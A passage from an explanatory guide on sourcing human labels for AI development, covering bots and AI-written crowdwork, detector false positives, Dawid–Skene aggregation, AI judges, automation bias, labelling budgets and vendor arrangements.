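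People should still decide what a model is for, even when its judgments are more accurate than an expert's. Suppose a test costs $500 and a model correctly estimates a 2% chance that it will reveal a treatable cancer. At that rate, testing costs $25,000 for each cancer found. The model's estimate may be better than any physician's, but diagnostic accuracy doesn't determine whether finding a cancer is worth $25,000. Physicians, patients and whoever funds the care have to decide that, along with how much discomfort or delay is acceptable. Any system that orders tests must stop somewhere, so a developer who leaves these choices out of the instructions has still made them.

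Experts also know things that aren't in any text a model could have been trained on. A chemist may know that a published reaction works only with one supplier's catalyst, and a lawyer may know which clauses a particular regulator always questions. Developers can collect this knowledge by asking experts to describe cases in which the standard advice failed. Since reviewers can't look these answers up, experts should record what they saw, how often it happened and who else could confirm it.

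## Keeping out bots, false identities and AI-written answers

Someone who submits answers as a chemist may have automated the work, used several accounts, lied about where they live or what they studied, or passed off a chatbot's answers as their own. A developer who audits the answers usually assumes that a chemist wrote them. People often call all of these deceptions "bots", but each damages data differently, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

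### Four problems and the groups they threaten

Automated respondents mainly threaten general samples, because almost anyone can join some online panels and opinion questions have no correct answers that would expose a program. A program that clicks at random pulls the result towards an even split. An AI agent with a steady preference can do more harm. For example, if 48% of British adults prefer the gentle version of a chatbot to the blunt one, but one respondent in ten is an agent that always picks the gentle version, the survey result will be 53% for the gentle version (0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 100), and the wrong version will win. Recruiting more people won't help if the share of agents stays the same.

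One person with several accounts does the most damage where a developer relies on independent votes, as with general samples and panels of skilled raters. If one person holds two of a panel's three accounts and gives the same answer from both, that person decides every item. When each rater is right 80% of the time, this lowers the majority's accuracy from 90% to 80%, while the agreement rate rises because the two accounts always agree.

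A false location spoils a national sample or a language task. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts selling worker identities on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. False credentials matter most among experts, because a manager usually can't judge their work. When the news site The Markup (2026) advertised a job, one applicant claimed to have built its website, and several gave work histories that matched the advertisement almost perfectly but made little sense for their supposed employers.

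Undisclosed AI use mainly threatens work by skilled raters and experts, because they write explanations, reference answers and rubrics that a chatbot can produce fluently. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which trained Google's models, was supposed to employ authorities in their fields. Futurism reports that internal documents obtained by Inc. describe gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024.

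AI-written answers make supposedly human judgements resemble those of existing models. Suppose a model agrees with honest raters on 70% of comparisons, and raters secretly copy its choice on a fifth of them. Its measured agreement with the raters rises to 76% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100), although the model hasn't improved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) showed this effect when raters were openly given AI suggestions. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but many people adopted them, and models scored significantly higher when tested against the resulting labels.

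*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) found that AI-written answers to opinion surveys were also more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when they described social groups.

A developer testing a reward model may not notice the damage from bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the preference labels used to train small reward models. The reward signal halved once between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupt, but the usual measure, accuracy on pairs of answers, hardly changed. Labels copied from a chatbot may have a different effect, because their errors follow a pattern.

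### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

The best-known figures on AI-written answers come from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), in which 44 MTurk workers wrote 46 usable summaries of medical abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's, and it attributed 33% to 46% of the new summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

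*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up co-written by Prolific staff, randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the same task. Estimated AI use was 27.6% among workers given no special instructions and 15.9% among those asked directly not to use AI and shown the abstract as an image. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was much less useful, since only 11 of the 31 whose behaviour strongly indicated AI use admitted it.

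The apparently AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords (40%, compared with 31% for the others) but were much more alike. The direct request also reduced the number of keywords in the summaries that people seem to have written themselves.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed typing records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter AI use, about 9% submitted answers that they had apparently not typed themselves, a figure that isn't comparable with those from 2023 because the tasks and methods differed. The participants who submitted such answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a developer who hires or promotes people by test score may be selecting those who use chatbots.

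### How many survey respondents are AI agents?

An AI agent can complete a whole survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks while keeping a consistent persona. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

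The experiment shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that a real agent would also need an account with a credible history, on a platform that looks for suspicious patterns across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

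Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study of 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. The researchers' detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk as AI agents, and no more than about 1% on any other platform. They concluded that differences in the quality of human respondents were a much larger problem than agents, and that panels that recruit their own participants, as Prolific does, did best.

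Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Two of the study's authors work at Prolific and a third used to advise it. In a test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from only five systems, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises other agents. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would still have a 29% chance of flagging none of 124, so the few detections outside MTurk could all be mistakes.

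Westwood, who had declined to join the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific hasn't released the detector. Each side now criticises the other for withholding the tool behind its main result. Both have good reasons not to publish their tools, but readers then have to take both results partly on trust.

In an independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them, so the researchers kept the five best. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of those five, while every commercial AI agent given simple instructions did.

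| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

With about 200 people or fewer from each platform, Prolific's figure did not differ statistically from the in-person one. This supports Gordon's finding that some platforms contain few agents. The other percentages don't measure the share of agents, because people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail the tests. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

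The suspicious responses also changed a result. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did (2.33 versus 0.86). After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

The tests never caught one agent, whose designer knew all of them in advance. But it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and took nearly three times as long as a person. That expense and delay protect cheap surveys well, but do very little to protect an expert task that pays $100.

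### What the defences cost honest people

| Defence | What it helps to establish | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document matched to a photograph | A real, distinct person opened the account | Excludes people without documents; a leak can expose the rest |
| Official register | Somebody with this name holds the licence | Excludes skilled people in fields without licences |
| Long-term performance record | The account has produced good work for months | Keeps out newcomers; one false accusation can follow a worker |
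| Process data, such as typing and timing | A person composed the answer on the page | Can flag people who dictate, use assistive software or draft elsewhere |
| Live interview | The person understands the subject | Takes time; may penalise nervous people |
| Monitored work | The person did this task themselves | Can record private messages; some good workers will refuse |

The right combination of checks depends on the group. Experts should go through a register check and a live interview, since there are few of them and each influences a lot of data. Ten-minute interviews with 1,067 members of the public would take 178 hours, so an identity check and some process data are more realistic for a survey. For skilled raters, a developer can also use their performance records and occasional live tasks.

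Identity checks are a strong defence against duplicate accounts. The vendor CloudResearch requires a government document and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on its Connect platform. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among the people most likely to refuse biometric checks. Online surveys were especially useful for reaching these groups, and weighting may not make up for their absence.

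Storing identity data also creates a risk. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that contractors sued Mercor after a breach, alleging that the breach had exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. One complaint cites public reports of about three terabytes of video and identity-verification data, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. A vendor can reduce this risk by recording that someone passed a check and then, where the law allows, deleting the documents.

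Strict checks may not work as well as platforms claim. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) considers identity-vetted settings less risky than open ones, but notes that nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures against people determined to evade them.

### Why half of the flagged work may be honest

Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. On average, it will flag 45 AI-written submissions and 47.5 honest ones:

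honest share of flagged work = 47.5 / (47.5 + 45) = 51%

This happens because honest submissions outnumber the others by 19 to 1. The same detector would give very different results if AI use were rarer or more common.

| Submissions that are AI-written | AI-written and flagged, per 1,000 | Honest and flagged, per 1,000 | Honest share of flagged work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
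| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% |

The better a vendor deters AI use, the larger the share of its accusations that will be false. Honest raters who submit more work are also more likely to be flagged. One who submits 20 pieces in a week has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an honest rater will get five or more flags in 20 submissions only about 0.3% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, because someone who always writes formal, tidy English may be flagged every time. A second text detector could easily make the same mistake, so a different kind of evidence, such as a typing record, is more useful. If a check of typing records had the same error rates as the detector but made its mistakes independently, only about 6% of the submissions that failed both would be honest.

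Text detectors can't help when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers. For such tasks, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, compare raters with each other and with a chatbot. When the chatbot chooses A, careful raters will sometimes reject A, and they will tend to reject it in the same comparisons. Among these comparisons where the chatbot chooses A, the method therefore measures how often a rater matches a colleague on the same comparison, and subtracts how often the rater's answer to one comparison matches the colleague's answer to a different one. Someone who copies the chatbot chooses A every time, so the two rates are about equal and the score is close to zero.

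In simulations based on real labels, this was the most robust of the methods tested on mixed groups of raters. However, it assumes that honest raters judge in broadly similar ways, so a careful person with unusual tastes could also get a low score. This is another reason to treat the score as grounds for a review and not as proof.

### Reviewing a flagged worker

Many researchers punish workers on weaker evidence than this. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. 44 of these had noticed AI use, most often because of the writing style or an unusually fast completion time. 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

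Writing style is a poor basis for such penalties. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which AI-written texts were recognised only about 40% of the time. Other warning signs are ambiguous too. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists warning signs such as concerns about payment and a refusal to give professional details, but an honest person may have good reasons for both.

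The developer should decide separately what to do with the data and what to do with the worker. Leaving one doubtful answer out of a training set does little harm, so modest evidence is enough. If there are many doubtful answers, the developer should compare results with and without them, in case the detector is flagging answers from a particular kind of person. Withholding pay or closing an account requires much stronger evidence, and the worker should have a chance to reply first.

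A reviewer should first check what the rules said. Some people use AI only to translate instructions or improve their grammar (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*), and "do not use AI" leaves unclear whether this is allowed. The reviewer should then tell the worker which submission caused concern and what kind of evidence there is, without disclosing details of the detector.

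Next, the reviewer should compare any typing record with the finished text, as the researchers did for every flagged participant in the study of 928 people. Copying or pasting alone proves little, because people also copy text for innocent reasons. In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, and many of the answers looked AI-written.

If the record doesn't settle the matter, the reviewer can offer a short paid conversation or a similar supervised task. An expert who wrote a rubric should be able to explain why one criterion is worth eight points and another only two. The reviewer should judge the substance of the explanation, because fluency is weak evidence of honesty in both speech and writing.

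A worker who loses the first decision should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in it. A worker who is cleared should receive full pay, and the vendor should delete the flag from their performance record. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 92 or so flagged submissions in the example would take about 23 hours. The detector will also have missed about five AI-written submissions, so reviewers should inspect a random sample of unflagged work. They should also count how many flags they overturn. If they overturn half, the vendor can't justify automatic penalties.

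## Combining the groups' judgements with one another and with AI labels

Honest people may label the same item differently, and an AI judge may give it yet another label. If they were all answering the same question, the developer can often combine their labels into one that is more reliable than any single label. But combining answers to different questions can hide the answer that matters most.

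### Majority votes and shared errors

A majority vote helps when raters make independent errors. If each rater is right 75% of the time, a vote among three is right 84% of the time, and a vote among five is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose that one item in five contains a trap, such as a daily dose of methotrexate that looks normal to most readers. Each rater is right on 15% of the trap items and 90% of the others, so their overall accuracy is still 75%.

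| Number of raters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, one item in five is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 80% |

Adding raters corrects random slips on ordinary items. On trap items, where most raters lack the knowledge needed to answer correctly, it makes the majority more reliably wrong, and no way of counting votes can supply that knowledge.

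AI judges share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three datasets about logical relations between sentences. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

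On the main dataset r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391). The corresponding figures for human annotators on the three datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

The nine judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel, though a developer seldom knows in advance which judge is best. The judges were mostly 2025 models. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

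High agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from six older models and three doctoral students on 300 pairs of answers. Any two models agreed on about 90% to 96% of the pairs, and any two students on 77% to 80%. The models may have agreed more because they made fewer careless mistakes, or because they had more tendencies in common.

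### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is, even when nobody knows the correct labels. It alternates between two estimates:

1. Give each item a provisional label, usually the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to each type of item. Also count how common each type is.
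3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain items fractionally, until the results stop changing.

Suppose that three raters mark answers as safe or unsafe, half of the answers are unsafe, and step 2 has produced these estimates:

| Rater | Marks an unsafe answer as unsafe | Marks a safe answer as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
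| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% |

Rater A marks a new answer as unsafe, while B and C mark it as safe. Step 3 compares how well each possible truth would explain those three labels:

if unsafe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

if safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, although the majority called it safe. If only 10% of all answers were unsafe, the same three labels would give a probability of 31%, because a false alarm from A would then be a more likely explanation.

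The method records different kinds of error separately, so it is useful for strict or lenient raters. If a strict rater marks 95% of unsafe answers and 40% of safe ones as unsafe, their "unsafe" labels are weak evidence, but their "safe" labels are strong evidence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how difficult each item is.

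*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated raters, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Its advantage was about three points when none of the simulated raters was adversarial. The simulated votes were independent, as the method assumes, so these results are close to a best case. In Kohli's experiment, where the judges shared errors, Dawid–Skene and a similar method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

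Dawid–Skene fails on shared errors because it infers reliability from agreement. If most raters choose the longer answer without reading, they will be scored as reliable, and the careful rater who disagrees will get less weight. Gold items can prevent this because their labels are fixed in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, used them to set each crowdworker's initial error rates, and treated its in-house experts as if they had already given 50 correct labels. Gold items are even more important with only two labellers, since there is no majority when they disagree. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) therefore started from 400 human labels when it combined two AI labellers.

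The method also needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each rater has a table of 25 error rates, so 300 items give an average of only 12 observations per entry. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates fewer quantities by using the fact that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. For each quality being rated, such as coherence or relevance, it gives each AI judge one reliability figure and four thresholds. Separate figures are useful because the best judge of one quality may be among the worst on another. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores matched human ratings more closely than scores from the other combining methods Ahn tested. But it too assumes that judges' errors are independent, and if the judges are about equally reliable, a plain average works nearly as well.

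### When the groups answer different questions

All these methods estimate a single true answer, so they are unsuitable when each group is answering a different question. Suppose 20 lay readers call an answer about methotrexate good and two clinicians call it dangerous. A pooled vote would give it 91% approval, and Dawid–Skene would probably score the clinicians as unreliable. Weighting the lay readers to match the population would make their ratings more representative, but no more accurate about the dose.

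The developer should instead collect a score for each question, then decide how the scores relate. In this invented example, Answer A is clear and friendly but wrongly recommends a daily dose, while Answer B gives the right dose in awkward prose.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from clinicians (0–10) | 3 | 8 |
| Following the guidelines, from skilled raters (0–10) | 10 | 5 |
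| Clarity, from a general sample (0–10) | 10 | 4 |
| Average with equal weights | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Average with half the weight on correctness | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Average of the other two scores, if correctness is at least 7 | Rejected | 4.5 |

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Even with half the weight on correctness, Answer A ranks first because its style makes up for a potentially fatal dose. A slightly higher weight on correctness would put Answer B first, but another dangerous answer with even better prose could still win. A minimum correctness requirement would reject such answers however well they were written.

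Weighted sums work better when strength in one quality can reasonably make up for weakness in another, as with warmth and brevity. Jin and colleagues gave relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness equal weight in their general-purpose dataset, but noted that medical applications may need to put correctness first.

Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. Correctness scores of 6.9 and 7.1 may differ only by chance, yet one answer fails and the other passes. In training, a model would get no credit for improving from 2 to 6. A developer could therefore use a strict minimum when deciding whether to release a model, and use the clinicians' full scores to train it.

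Reporting the scores separately preserves the most information, but somebody must still decide which model to release. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is a checklist on which people who use AI judges explain how they compute the final score and state whether they also present unaggregated results.

When an answer must pass several checks, the order of the checks affects the total cost but not which answers pass. Suppose a guideline check costs $1 per answer, a clinician's check costs $20, and 30% of 1,000 answers break the guidelines. Checking the guidelines first costs $15,000 in total, because only 700 answers then go to clinicians. If the clinicians go first and reject 10%, the total is $20,900.

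### Skywork-Reward-V2

AI judges are so much cheaper than people that a developer may want them to label nearly everything. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest published attempts in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference comparisons of very uneven quality from public datasets, then used people and AI judges to select 26 million for training reward models.

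Fewer than 20 trained annotators first checked a small gold set. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. AI judges then labelled a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and tested it against the gold set. When the reward model made a mistake, the researchers looked for up to eight similar comparisons in the unchecked data for the AI judges to label next. The judges' instructions included similar examples that people had already labelled. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

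The second stage used no new human labels. If the reward model agreed with a comparison's existing label, the program could keep it without using the AI judges. Otherwise, the judges decided. A second reward model, trained only on comparisons that people had checked, provided another test.

To see how well each method reproduced human judgements, Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold set in several ways.

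| Method | Agreement on objective comparisons | Agreement on subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges only | 75% | 63% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human guidance and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

This doesn't prove that guided AI judges are more accurate than people. The gold labels came from people who had used AI tools, so the labels may contain some of the same errors the AI judges make. The similar examples also came from the gold set, and the judges could have learned the habits of that small group of annotators from them. The annotators discarded comparisons when they couldn't tell which answer was better, so the results provide little evidence about close calls.

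The effect on the reward models is more persuasive. In a test of one round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they had search and AI tools as well.

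Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues wrote that they had not obtained satisfactory results without people. But many of their AI judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they couldn't afford to run the best reasoning models of the time on the whole dataset, so current models might do much better alone.

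### Choosing which items go to people

Liu and colleagues chose new items by looking at the reward model's mistakes. Miranda and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), instead trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels. They used the predictions to decide which items people should label. To train such a predictor, a developer first needs items with both kinds of label.

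A simpler method is to send people only the items on which AI judges disagree. In Kohli's results, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, so people would have had to label more than two-thirds of the dataset. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 items, but 29 of those labels were wrong, and this method would have missed them.

Routing by a single model's confidence has a similar weakness. To study hostile comments, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on either human or AI labels. The classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A moderator who reviewed only the least confident decisions would therefore see fewer of the errors made by the classifiers trained on AI labels.

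People should also label items for which a mistake would be serious, however confident the AI judge is, and a random sample of everything else. The developer should estimate the judge's overall accuracy from a random sample of all items. Using only the uncertain items would make the judge look less accurate than it is, because they are harder than average.

### People who accept AI suggestions too readily

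Developers can also show people the AI's label and ask them to correct it. This saves time, but it can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants decided whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

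Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct ones, so the extra work did not reduce their overall accuracy. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

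About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. In the version published the following year, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that success depends partly on who reviews the AI's work.

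Participants corrected 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. People who don't understand the guidelines well are therefore a poor safeguard against an AI judge that misapplies them.

Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without suggestions. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in most real work. When errors are rare, reviewers may become less watchful.

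As with AI critiques, people should record their own label before seeing the AI's. If that is too slow, the developer can make accepting a suggestion take as much effort as correcting it, and plant some wrong suggestions as gold items. Three people who have seen the same suggestion are not independent raters, so the developer should not treat their majority vote as independent agreement.

### A budget for 10,000 items

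Suppose a developer needs one label for each of 10,000 items. A label costs 1 cent from an AI judge, $1 from a skilled rater and $20 from an expert. These prices, and the error rates below, are hypothetical.

| Type of item | Number | AI judge is wrong | Skilled rater is wrong | Expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Hard to judge | 2,000 | 20% | 10% | 9% |
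| Needs specialist knowledge | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 5% |

For each type of item, the developer should choose the labeller with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = price of the label + chance of an error × cost of an error

If an error costs $20, the expected cost of labelling an item that is hard to judge is $4.01 with AI (0.01 + 0.20 × 20) and $3.00 with a skilled rater (1 + 0.10 × 20). The skilled rater is the better choice, even though the label itself costs 100 times as much.

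| Cost of one error | Routine items | Hard items | Specialist items | Spending on labels | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | AI judge | AI judge | AI judge | $100 | 840 |
| $20 | AI judge | Skilled raters | AI judge | $2,080 | 640 |
| $100 | AI judge | Skilled raters | Experts | $22,070 | 390 |
| $1,000 | Skilled raters | Skilled raters | Experts | $29,000 | 355 |
| $10,000 | Experts | Experts | Experts | $200,000 | 300 |

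Skilled raters never label the specialist items, because in this example they know no more about the subject than the AI judge. Experts take over those items once an error costs about $80. They take over the routine items only once an error costs about $3,800, because they make just one fewer error per 200 of those items than skilled raters do.

A developer with a fixed budget should first assign people to the items where they prevent the most errors per dollar. Moving the hard items from the AI judge to skilled raters costs about $10 for each error prevented. Moving the specialist items to experts costs about $80, and moving the routine items to skilled raters about $198. With $5,000, the developer could therefore pay skilled raters for all the hard items and experts for 146 of the specialist ones.

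The example leaves out repeated labels. If skilled raters' errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 2.8% of the hard items and cost $3 per item, making it cheaper and more accurate than one expert. But items are often hard for a reason that affects every rater, so the developer should test majority voting on a small sample before relying on it.

It also assumes that the developer can sort the items correctly. If the developer mistook 200 specialist items for routine ones and sent them to the AI judge instead of experts, it should expect 50 more errors. To measure the error rates, the developer might first pay experts $4,000 to check 200 random items. That would be worthwhile if each error cost $1,000, but not if it cost $1.

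### Do developers still need human labels?

The case for replacing people with AI is strongest for labelling training data. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments for $28, compared with $316 for 3,800 human labels. They trained four types of classifier on each set and tested them against human verdicts. Three of the four did better with the AI labels. When they trained on 3,800 labels from each source, the AI labels were about as good as the human ones. AI labelling also spares people from reading thousands of hostile comments.

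AI labels can also be more consistent than people's. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web pages, six people sorted documents into categories such as subject and educational level. Each person agreed more, on average, with two AI models than with the other people. This could mean the models were close to a sensible consensus, and each person differed from it in their own way.

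The case for keeping human raters is strongest in testing. Without their 1,200 items, each with several human labels, Hakimi and colleagues would not have known that the AI labels worked. The human labels also showed that all the AI labellers marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did. If a developer replaced the human test set with AI labels, a classifier could score well by reproducing that error. Eckman and colleagues call evaluation without people circular for this reason. They also warn that models trained on other models' output can lose diversity and accumulate errors over time.

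A developer can use a few human labels to correct an estimate based on many AI labels. Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 500 of them, it approves 79% and people approve 74%. The judge is about 5 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 75%. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

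Developers still need people for questions about how people react. An AI judge may accurately predict whether British adults will find a reply cold, but only British adults can confirm the prediction, and their opinions may change.

The number of human labels these checks need hardly depends on the size of the dataset. As in a survey, about 1,067 random items are enough for a 3-point margin of error, whether the developer has 100,000 AI labels or 26 million. The developer should repeat the check after changing the AI judge, the guidelines or the kind of item, because the old sample doesn't measure how the new combination performs.

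## Pay, contracts and working conditions

The worker receives only part of what a developer pays for a label. The $20 paid for an expert label may also have to cover a vendor's recruiters, software, reviewers and profit. The worker's share and working conditions depend partly on how the developer buys the work.

### Four ways to buy human data

On a self-service panel such as Prolific, the developer writes the task, chooses who can see it and sets the pay. In a managed project, the developer describes the data it wants, and a vendor such as Scale AI recruits, trains and supervises the workers. An expert marketplace such as Mercor finds people with a particular background, then either introduces them to the developer or manages them itself. A developer can also employ its own raters, as xAI did with its tutors. Contracts vary, but the table shows who usually controls what.

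| Way of buying | Who writes the instructions | Who checks the work | Who may learn the developer's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service panel | The developer | The developer, after the platform has vetted participants | Anyone who sees the task |
| Managed project | The developer and the vendor | The vendor, then the developer on a sample | The vendor's managers and, in part, its workers |
| Expert marketplace | Usually the developer | Whichever company runs the project | The marketplace and the experts |
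| Own staff | The developer | The developer | Its employees |

Vendors protect their customers' secrets by telling workers very little. Dzieza found that Mercor's workers usually know the customer only as "the client", and that those who discover its name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. This secrecy makes the data worse, because raters who don't know what the data is for have less information to help them interpret vague instructions. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that secrecy also weakens workers' bargaining power, because they can't prove their experience to another employer.

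Developers often get human data in several ways at once because each suits a different job. A developer might survey the public through a panel, hire oncologists through a marketplace and let only its own staff see an unreleased model. Using several vendors also lets it compare prices and gives it a fallback if one becomes unusable.

In June 2025 Meta invested roughly $14 billion in Scale AI for a large minority stake, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, then began to withdraw their work, although OpenAI said it had started to do so before the deal. Developers have good reason to avoid a vendor that a rival partly owns, because the vendor's projects reveal where their models are weak. Less than a year later, Meta paused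 its own work with Mercor after a data breach, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

Employing raters directly gives a developer more control but doesn't necessarily make the raters' jobs more secure. In September 2025, xAI cut about 500 jobs from its own annotation team.

### What vendors' revenue includes

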